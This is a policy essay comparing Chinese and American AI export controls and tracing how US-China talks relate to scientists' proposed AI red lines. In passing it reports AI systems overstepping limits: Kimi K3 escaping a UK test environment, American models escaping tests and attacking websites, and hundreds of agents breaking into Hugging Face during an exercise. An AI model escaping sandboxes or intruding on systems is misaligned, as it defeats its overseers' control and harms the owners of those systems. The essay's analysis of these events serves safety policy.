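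This model meets the size threshold exactly but falls short of the computation threshold by a factor of eleven. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to train it on about 333 trillion tokens. If all 2 trillion parameters were active for every token, training on 30 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold.

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, reports that by 20 October no published Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations in training. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. So for now, only the size threshold affects Chinese companies.

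A company can also design its model to stay below the size threshold. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, would take twice as much computation to train on the same data as the one in the example. It would probably be more capable, but it would reach neither threshold.

Neither threshold measures what a model can do to a computer network. Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber work, but the size threshold does not cover it because no Z.ai model has 2 trillion parameters. The computation threshold does not cover it either. Of the technical thresholds, only the top-ten rank could apply to it.

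### What counts as the global top ten

Under the draft, a model's rank can come from the main Chinese or foreign testing organisations or from large industrial platforms. The ranking may measure overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. The ministries didn't choose a ranking organisation, and the existing rankings often disagree. ChinaTalk concludes that a place in the top ten on one narrow measure might be enough for a model to need a licence.

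This is a poor measure of danger. A model could need a licence because it is unusually safe, or because it is cheap and many people use it. Rank also falls over time. If a model is the world's eighth best at cyberattacks in January and four better ones come out by June, it drops to twelfth and may no longer need a licence, even though it is just as good at breaking into networks.

A falling rank makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, because a technology has no value to competitors once they have something better. The ministry plans to revise the whole catalogue on this basis. It promised journalists that it would remove technologies that are no longer advanced, in answers reprinted by the technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A safety regulator would instead relax a limit when defences improved, which may happen much later or not at all.

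### Easier rules for publishing than for selling

The ministries treat open weights leniently in two ways. The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to publish a restricted technology for the first time would get an automatic licence or similar treatment. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an account of the ministry's statement in the state-run Global Times, says such exports could go ahead once the company had registered them. According to Akin, the ministry hasn't yet released all the details.

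The proposed treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or another online service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or other device | Outside the controls |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| As published weights | Automatic licence may apply |
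| As weights delivered to one foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

The first rows make sense for safety, because a company that runs its model as a service can still block dangerous requests. The last two rows apply the stricter rule to the safer release. A foreign bank that buys the weights to run on its own computers is a single customer whose identity the ministry can check, while published weights are available to everyone, including criminals. Yet the sale needs an ordinary licence, whereas publication would go through more or less automatically.

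The order is easier to understand as industrial policy. Open models have won Chinese companies users and influence around the world, and the ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation. Publishing weights also reveals less than a full technology transfer would, because the company can keep its training data and code private. Controls on weights that are already public would achieve little. But ChinaTalk notes that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models quickly, before the catalogue becomes final.

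Chinese companies have continued to publish models under the interim rules. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that a social media account run by the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. They did so within six days of the rules being announced. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly, but its account is consistent with Moonshot's release on 4 November of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the strongest open model.

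DeepSeek registered even though none of its models had reached 2 trillion parameters. The company may have thought that the top-ten rank or another entry applied, or it may have registered to be safe. With thresholds this loose, registering as a precaution is little burden as long as approval is quick.

### Bans on attack tools

The draft's ban on exporting certain cyber technologies is the part closest to the scientists' red lines. It covers AI systems that write malicious code, adapt it to evade defences and vary it automatically to avoid detection, if they meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. AI that helps people find security flaws would need a licence if it met specified benchmarks. This lighter treatment is reasonable because defenders also use such tools to find and repair flaws.

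Like the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, the ban concerns what a technology can do. It also specifies which targets matter, while the Beijing signatories mentioned only serious losses. But it covers only exports, so a Chinese company could still develop such a tool and use it in China. The scientists thought no AI system anywhere should be able to carry out such attacks on its own.

It is also unclear when a general-purpose model would count as an attack tool. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the ministry may consider whether a system is designed specially or mainly for sensitive targets when classifying it. A chatbot that is very good at writing malicious code might then escape the ban, although an equally capable specialised program wouldn't. If the ministry looked only at test results, the ban could apply to the chatbot too, and the company couldn't use the automatic licence for open source,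 which covers only restricted technologies.

### Chinese companies hold back abilities and weights

Some companies have gone further than the interim rules require. In November 2026 the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the newest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing its weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

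Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the October proposal, but the timing leaves some doubt about how strong the link is. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only 19 days after the announcement, which is hardly enough time to remove attack material from the training data and train a large model again. Either Moonshot had decided earlier, perhaps after hearing from officials, or it reduced the model's cyber ability late in training, which would make the change easier for someone with the weights to undo.

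Avoiding bad publicity among foreign customers was another reason to act. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing attack material from the training data a good compromise between cost and effect, but says no method can eliminate the risk.

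Alibaba's decision is the weakest evidence of a safety motive. The company already sold access to several of its stronger Qwen models without publishing their weights, and withholding the weights makes customers pay Alibaba instead of running the model themselves. It also keeps the model outside the proposed controls, as long as foreigners use it only as an online service. Alibaba may also have had safety in mind, but it had good reason to withhold the weights anyway.

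Even so, the companies' conduct is closer to a release threshold than the government's draft is. Tencent and Moonshot examined a dangerous ability and changed the model before publishing it. But outsiders can't tell what level of ability the companies considered too high, or whether either would have kept the weights private if it had failed to reduce that ability.

### American support for open models and voluntary tests

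American policy also favours open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models, partly because foreign companies and researchers might build on them and adopt American technology. It left developers to decide whether to release their models. Chinese officials have a similar reason to encourage their own companies' releases. Either government would lose influence abroad if its companies stopped publishing while the other country's companies continued.

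An executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for government testing of models before deployment. Developers take part voluntarily, so one determined to publish can decline the test, and a bad result doesn't in itself prevent a release. The tests can still be useful, because a developer that learns of a dangerous ability in time can reduce it or delay publication, and officials learn what will soon be available to attackers.

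### Four weeks of limits on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department took a much stronger measure against one company. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called this extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

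The department then allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. By 6 July, less than four weeks after imposing the limit, it had withdrawn the order, which a weekly bulletin from a trade centre in Shenzhen, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed among the main American trade measures.

In its June order, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of a closed model even though the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. The Chinese ministries' draft would leave such use unrestricted but restrict transfers of the technology. The American approach covers more of the cases in which a foreign customer might use a model for an attack. The Chinese approach covers most of the important ways a competitor might copy the technology, although a competitor could still learn something from a model's answers.

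The letter applied to named models from a named company and didn't set a general level of ability at which other developers could expect a similar letter. OpenAI, for example, couldn't have used it to work out whether its next model would need a licence. A government can act quickly this way when a model surprises it, but developers can't plan around such a rule, and another government can't easily agree to match it.

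### Export controls stop at publication

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of Mythos or Fable, so the June order didn't test what the government could do about open weights. A licence requirement covering every foreigner would in practice rule out a public download, because nobody could stop foreigners from downloading the weights. But American export rules generally don't apply to technology already published, and a company could argue that posting the weights for everyone takes them outside the rules. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

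The earlier American rule on weights didn't cover open models. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required companies to get licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk dates the rule's withdrawal to May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the formal repeal came only on 16 November 2026.

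American officials have even less power over weights that a Chinese company publishes. They can discourage Americans from using the model, but they can't stop Moonshot from posting it. They can limit the computing power available to train its next model. The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export rules use for chips.

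That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, since each counts for roughly 15,800 units. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed for this kind of work, they would need almost a year to train the 2-trillion-parameter model in the example above and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can still use chips in China, so the rule won't completely prevent such training. The rule also sets the same limit for harmless models, such as a translation system, as for dangerous ones that can break into networks.

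### Official tests of Chinese models

American and British officials measure dangerous abilities directly, including in models their governments can't regulate. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute each tested GLM-5.2 in July, and a joint evaluation placed Kimi K3 about six months behind American frontier models. These tests correspond much more closely to the red lines than a parameter count does.

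Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 also broke out of one of the UK AI Security Institute's testing environments. Unlike some American models that had escaped from tests, it didn't then try to break into other companies' websites. The researchers thought the incident showed that K3 lacked cybersecurity controls. The escape doesn't establish that K3 crossed a Beijing red line, because the cyberattack line requires the ability to cause serious damage and the replication line requires the model to copy itself. Still, an escape shows some of the skill a model would need for either, and anyone who has K3's weights can now study or strengthen that skill.

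American and British tests have no legal consequences for Chinese developers. If testers in London found that a new Kimi model could reliably complete a whole attack, they could warn defenders and tell Moonshot, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could keep the weights private. Under the October draft, the model's licence would depend more on its size than on the testers' result, unless the testers had placed it in a top ten.

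### Which criteria follow the danger

The criteria differ in what they measure and in how close they come to the five lines from Beijing.

| Criterion | Country and status | What it mainly measures | Nearest red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious-code technology that can attack critical systems | China, proposed ban | Danger | Cyberattacks |
| AI that finds security flaws | China, proposed licence | Danger, though also value to defenders | Cyberattacks |
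| Training on core or important data | China, proposed ban or licence | Sensitivity of the data | None |
| 10²⁶ operations | China, proposed licence | Investment and, roughly, general ability | None |
| 2 trillion parameters | China, proposed licence | Size | None |
| Global top ten | China, proposed licence | Commercial or technical rank | None |
| Voluntary testing | United States, in force | Danger, without a binding consequence | Depends on the test |
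| Named Anthropic models | United States, withdrawn | No stated general measure | Unclear |
| Remote computing power | United States, in force | Chinese companies' capacity to train models | None |

Size and training compute are some evidence of danger, because larger models with more training tend to be better at most things, including harmful ones. The Beijing signatories suggested compute thresholds for registration, so the Chinese register resembles their plan for enforcing the red lines more than the red lines themselves. But they wanted governments to register models for being powerful, while China requires a company to register a powerful model only when it is about to export it.

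None of the AI entries that Akin lists corresponds to the red line on weapons. The biomedical part of the draft bans exports of laboratory techniques for making pathogens more dangerous through genetic modification or repeated passage from host to host, but no entry limits how much a language model may help a person use them. No entry covers self-replication either, although the draft does cover agents that plan tasks, use tools and work together, abilities that would all help a model copy itself. Nor does any entry cover models that mislead their testers.

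The two countries' rules share one number, 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk traces it from a 2023 Biden executive order to the Diffusion Rule on exports and California's SB 53, and the Chinese ministry says it consulted international practice. The shared figure has little practical effect at the moment, because Washington has repealed the Diffusion Rule and no published Chinese model comes near 10²⁶ operations.

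Both countries' rules also leave published weights almost entirely alone. GLM-5.3 has been public since August, so the Chinese controls would not apply to it even if the ministry decided that its skill at finding flaws met the benchmark. An American company with an equally strong model could decline the government's tests and publish the weights, unless the Commerce Department sent it a letter first.

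## What the two governments took up

Chinese and American officials have held talks on AI since 2024, but they have not agreed to keep any model's weights private. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the American side, they also planned to compare how they test models before release. The IDAIS scientists had asked for steps like these, but in most cases the officials had other reasons to take them.

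### How to check for influence

An official step may resemble a scientists' demand without resulting from it. Four checks help to tell the difference:

- Access: did officials meet the scientists or receive their proposals?
- Wording: does the official text share unusual phrases or distinctions with one of the statements?
- Timing: did the statement come early enough to affect the official text?
- Other causes: would officials probably have taken the same step anyway?

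The scientists' access to officials is the easiest part to establish. In March 2024 they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, and in September 2026 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. But these meetings show only that officials could have heard the proposals.

Xi's statement that the development of AI must always be "under human control" is weak evidence that the scientists influenced him, because Chinese officials had used the phrase for years. He made the statement beside President Trump at the White House in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, thought it echoed almost word for word what Bengio and others had told the Security Council a day earlier. But China's ethical norms for AI had already required that AI always remain under human control in September 2021,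 two years before the first IDAIS meeting.

Xue Lan, who later signed three of the IDAIS statements, chaired the committee that issued those norms. Some of the scientists may therefore have influenced Chinese policy through national committees, without help from IDAIS.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the first text on the dangers of advanced AI that both governments signed, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories said that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned unintended problems of control. They agreed to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, but set no red lines and did not require developers to register models.

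The Oxford statement covers the same dangers, but it appeared only days before the summit. The British hosts had announced in early September that the summit would deal with the risks of frontier AI, so the statement probably came too late to change much. The summit did give Bengio, one of the scientists, a lasting official role leading the report that became the *International AI Safety Report*, but his scientific standing is enough to explain why the British government chose him.

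The two governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Researchers at Fudan University trace the talks to the meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese officials objected to American limits on chips. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate technical AI issues. The two governments issued no joint statement, so the talks left no text to compare with the red lines.

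A week later, ministers at the AI summit in Seoul agreed on wording close to that of the Beijing statement. They recognised that AI systems could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, including by replicating "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing signatories had written "explicit human approval and assistance" two months earlier. The ministers also listed deception, and help for non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons.

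This is the best evidence of influence in any official text. The timing fits, and Bengio had just delivered his interim report to the summit. But the ministers also used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which METR researchers had introduced in 2023, and several AI companies were already testing for such abilities. The drafters could have taken the idea from METR or the companies and added the words about approval themselves.

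China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement or the Seoul Declaration, which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union had adopted the day before. The United States signed both, so it is the only one of the two governments committed to the official wording closest to the scientists' red lines. That wording describes replication as a possible risk but does not forbid it.

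The ministers also promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They wanted proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. This time China signed and the United States refused.

Sixteen companies made a stronger promise in Seoul, to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only company from mainland China among them. Its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement in March, so the company knew about the red lines. The promise is voluntary, and the companies did not specify whether publishing weights counts as deployment, though it presumably does.

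### Nuclear weapons and China's risk framework

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is the clearest limit on AI that the two countries have accepted together, but it matches none of the five Beijing lines. The Beijing line on weapons covers models that help people design them, not the decision to use them.

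American policy is a better explanation for the understanding than IDAIS is. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

China's own documents are closer to the red lines. In September 2024, a national standards committee under China's internet regulator published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of risks included AI systems that acquire outside resources on their own, replicate themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. Two of these risks, replication and power seeking, are among the five Beijing red lines, which Chinese officials had heard about six months earlier.

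Version 2.0, from September 2025, went further and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also set out how to grade risks by where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The committee warned that a flaw in an open model can spread to the models built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train harmful ones. It did not conclude that developers should keep the weights of dangerous models private.

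The framework passes the checks on access and timing, and its wording overlaps with the Beijing statement. But AI safety researchers were commonly studying replication and power seeking by 2024, and China has its own experts on both, some of whom advise the government. IDAIS may have made the subjects more respectable in Beijing, but the overlap doesn't show that IDAIS is the reason they are in the framework. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

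### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 many of the IDAIS scientists took their demand to the United Nations. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational and robustly enforced. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety were its lead organisers.

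All four founders of the IDAIS series signed, as did Hinton and Xue Lan. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; Z.ai; and the Beijing Academy of AI.

The call has wider support than any of the IDAIS statements, but is less specific than the one from Beijing. Its organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that pretend to be human, but the campaign doesn't endorse any particular line. The organisers want scientists and diplomats to define the lines together. Leaving the lines undefined probably helped to attract signatures, but it also left governments without a draft to accept or reject.

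The United States replied within two days, although it didn't name the call. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later he had softened this position only slightly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as supporting diplomacy on AI as long as it does not "drift toward global governance".

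Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. The talks between Washington and Beijing could produce at most part of it, because the signatories called for an international agreement that would hold all developers of advanced AI to common rules.

### Beijing, May 2026: models and non-state actors

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May and said the two countries should work together on the development and governance of AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

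Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was more specific, telling CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which reports his remarks, links the new interest in AI and cybersecurity to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public.

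The governments' wording clearly resembles the scientists' London statement, but it need not have come from there. Less than four weeks before the summit, the scientists had focused mainly on attacks by non-state actors and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. "Non-state actors" is a standard term in security policy, and the Seoul ministers had used it in 2024. Mythos and similar models also gave both the scientists and the officials a reason to worry about hackers.

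Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require governments to stop developers from publishing any model that is dangerous in criminals' hands, or at least to delay publication until defenders are ready. He did not draw this conclusion, and the Chinese account of the agreement does not mention non-state actors. He may have meant mainly theft or customers who misuse closed models.

### September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

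The dialogue began when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as calling it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The earlier talks in Geneva don't contradict this, because they took place under Biden and outside those consultations.

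Before the AI dialogue began, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that keeping disputes such as the one over chips in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. The two governments instead started their AI talks inside the consultations on tariffs and trade. This gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but also makes it easier for either side to hold up the AI talks over an unrelated quarrel.

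Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. The White House also announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House promised the next exchange by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

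The American fact sheet does not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent entering websites or other internet resources without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

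The two triggers would produce very different numbers of reports. An agent that breaks into a company's server but does no damage would trigger a report under Triolo's proposal but not under Chan's. A channel limited to severe harm would often report incidents too late to prevent harm, but governments would find it easier to accept because they would reveal fewer of their companies' failures.

In 2024, the Venice signatories asked for national authorities that report incidents and prepare for severe ones, and for an international body to connect them. The incident channel is a small version of that idea, for two countries and without the international body. Recent events explain the channel better than the Venice proposal does, although the timing is consistent with the proposal having had some influence. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform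 Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Such an accident could easily look like a foreign attack, so each government had a practical reason to want a direct line.

The talks also resembled AI companies' proposals. That same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for a global alert system. He also wanted governments to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. His plan was closer to the Beijing and Venice statements than anything the two governments adopted was.

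Meanwhile, China launched its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July with 29 countries. No major Western democracy has joined. China has presented it to developing countries mainly as a way to share AI, whereas the Beijing and Venice signatories wanted international institutions that would enforce safety rules.

### November 2026: testing before release

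On 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue's next task in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that both sides expected to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Of the steps the two governments have planned together, this comes closest to a release threshold. In every statement, the scientists had demanded tests before deployment, and a shared rule would need, among other things, a common way of testing. But exchanging practices doesn't oblige anyone to test a model or to act on a bad result. CAISI was also already testing both American and Chinese models, so American officials had their own experience to draw on. The speech therefore fits the scientists' proposals but is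 weak evidence that the proposals prompted it.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) had gathered. Trump told the forum that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it". Xi called on the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In the Chinese account, Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. The same day, the two leaders and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration. It covered UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear war, but not AI, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

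On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation. In September he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The two positions are easier to reconcile if he objects to international bodies making rules but not to a deal between two presidents. He gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them.

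KJZZ also reports that growing technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. The outages put pressure on him to act on AI, and they are a likelier cause of his change of tone than the statements the scientists had been making for three years.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent told CNBC the same day that Trump and Xi had also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

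Bessent's descriptions of the agreement also differ in scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chooses its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Xinhua quoted Xi only on the general principle that AI must remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

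If the two governments confirm the understanding, it will extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to other military uses. It still won't match any of the five Beijing red lines, because the scientists did not include military command among them. It also does not affect published models. In the same interview, Bessent complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but the defence he proposed was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

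### The missed November date and the G20

The White House had promised the next exchange of the AI dialogue by November. Experts interviewed by VOA expected it around the Shenzhen summit and had modest hopes for it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments may count that as the exchange, but by early December neither government had announced a separate round at which officials compared their tests or defined an incident.

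The trade talks moved faster. Trump and Xi had also agreed on a trade board in May, and a working group on agriculture met under it in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026).

The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects the meeting to determine what happens to tariff cuts and the tariff truce. By the summer, the hosts had already cut the summit's agenda and were treating the summit partly as a backdrop for their meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026). Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The presidents may discuss the guardrails, but the G20 is very unlikely to agree on red lines before the Global Call's deadline.

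### Liu Chong's alternative to red lines

Liu Chong has proposed that governments use risk levels and response levels that change over time instead of an abstract red line. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security.

Under such a scheme, if a new model could find flaws in most office software, the two governments might place it at a high level and delay its publication, then lower the level once companies had repaired the flaws. A fixed red line would still forbid the ability, however good the defences became. The governments could also use levels for the incident channel, agreeing that only incidents above a certain level require a call.

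The two governments could disagree about the current level, or either could lower it whenever one of its own companies wanted to publish a model's weights. Preventing this would require agreed tests and a rule about who may change the level, as a release threshold also does. The Venice signatories had already moved toward graded levels when they added early warnings to the red lines, and China's Framework 2.0 also grades risks.

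Liu's proposal is not government policy, but his institute's ties suggest that at least some people near China's security services are thinking about how to make limits on AI workable, and that they might prefer graded responses over the scientists' absolute bans.

### Which demands have an official counterpart

The two governments have gone much further toward meeting some of the scientists' demands than others. For each demand, the table lists the closest step either government has taken, whether or not the scientists influenced it.

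| Scientists' demand | Closest official counterpart | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Lima statement on nuclear weapons; reported Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | Both, though only the Lima statement is in writing |
| Reporting of incidents | Incident channel of September 2026 | Both, without a definition of an incident |
| Testing before deployment | Planned exchange of testing practices | Both, according to Bessent |
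| Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state actors | Bessent's stated aim in May 2026 | United States; China's account omits it |
| No replication without approval | Seoul ministers' statement; China's framework | Each separately, as a risk and not as a ban |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Promise in Seoul to develop them | United States, but not China |
| International enforcement of red lines | None | Neither |
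| One third of AI research budgets for safety | None | Neither |
| Delayed release of dangerous open-weight models | None | Neither |

Both governments have accepted the demands that require the least sacrifice. They can report an incident or compare tests without giving up a model, but enforcement and delayed release would restrict their own companies.

None of the joint texts contains a request that developers withhold weights. Each government has discussed the dangers of open models in its own documents without making that request. China warned about their misuse in its framework. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, but said the government should monitor the risks and be ready to impose restrictions later. It did not specify how capable a model would have to be for restrictions to begin.

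## What limited the scientists' influence

The scientists' agreement matters only if it changes what officials later do, and so far officials have not acted on the most burdensome demands. Unofficial talks during the Cold War sometimes achieved more, and comparing the two helps explain why.

### How expert talks are supposed to reach governments

Political scientists call a network of specialists who share knowledge and beliefs about a problem an "epistemic community". Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) think such networks helped promote cooperation on nuclear arms control and could do the same for AI. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so their guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, is probably close to the organisers' own reasoning.

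The case for such talks rests on three premises:

- Experts can agree on technical questions even when their governments are hostile to each other.
- The experts' agreement reaches the people who make decisions.
- Those people then find an official agreement cheaper to reach.

Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* describes two ways talks might make agreement easier. Participants may think of policies that officials have missed, or learn enough about the other side's intentions to make its promises more believable. Guest and colleagues add that each country can learn from a public statement that the other's experts are worried too. Without that knowledge, both countries might skip precautions because each expects the other to skip them.

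### Whether the participants already agreed

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who will engage constructively, such as those keen to improve AI safety. They recommend a mix of opinions about the other countries, so that the group includes both hawks and doves. They don't recommend inviting people who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous.

This makes sense for a working meeting, but it makes the signatures weak evidence of what scientists in general believe. Even if 90% of all experts agreed with the Beijing statement, 24 experts picked at random would all agree with it only about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). The signatories' unanimity mostly reflects who came and who chose to sign.

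Some scientists in both countries dissent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence and has not signed the statements. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long argued that large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence. Someone who agrees with Zhu can still worry about criminals using AI for cyberattacks, but has less reason to expect systems like today's to escape human control.

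Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, accepts in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the dangers are real but objects to how American institutions define them. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect some companies and make export controls look respectable. The Venice signatories, several of them from Tsinghua, had asked for safety cases and early-warning thresholds. Even a Chinese reader who shares the signatories' fears may therefore distrust the terms they used.

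Choosing like-minded participants doesn't necessarily prevent influence. The Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, also admitted only people the organising committee had invited. Debates there were still often heated, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018).

### How freely Chinese signatories can disagree

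Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American ones. These ties may limit what they can say and make others unsure how to interpret it. The guide describes the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting, as a quasi-government organisation with money from the central government and the city.

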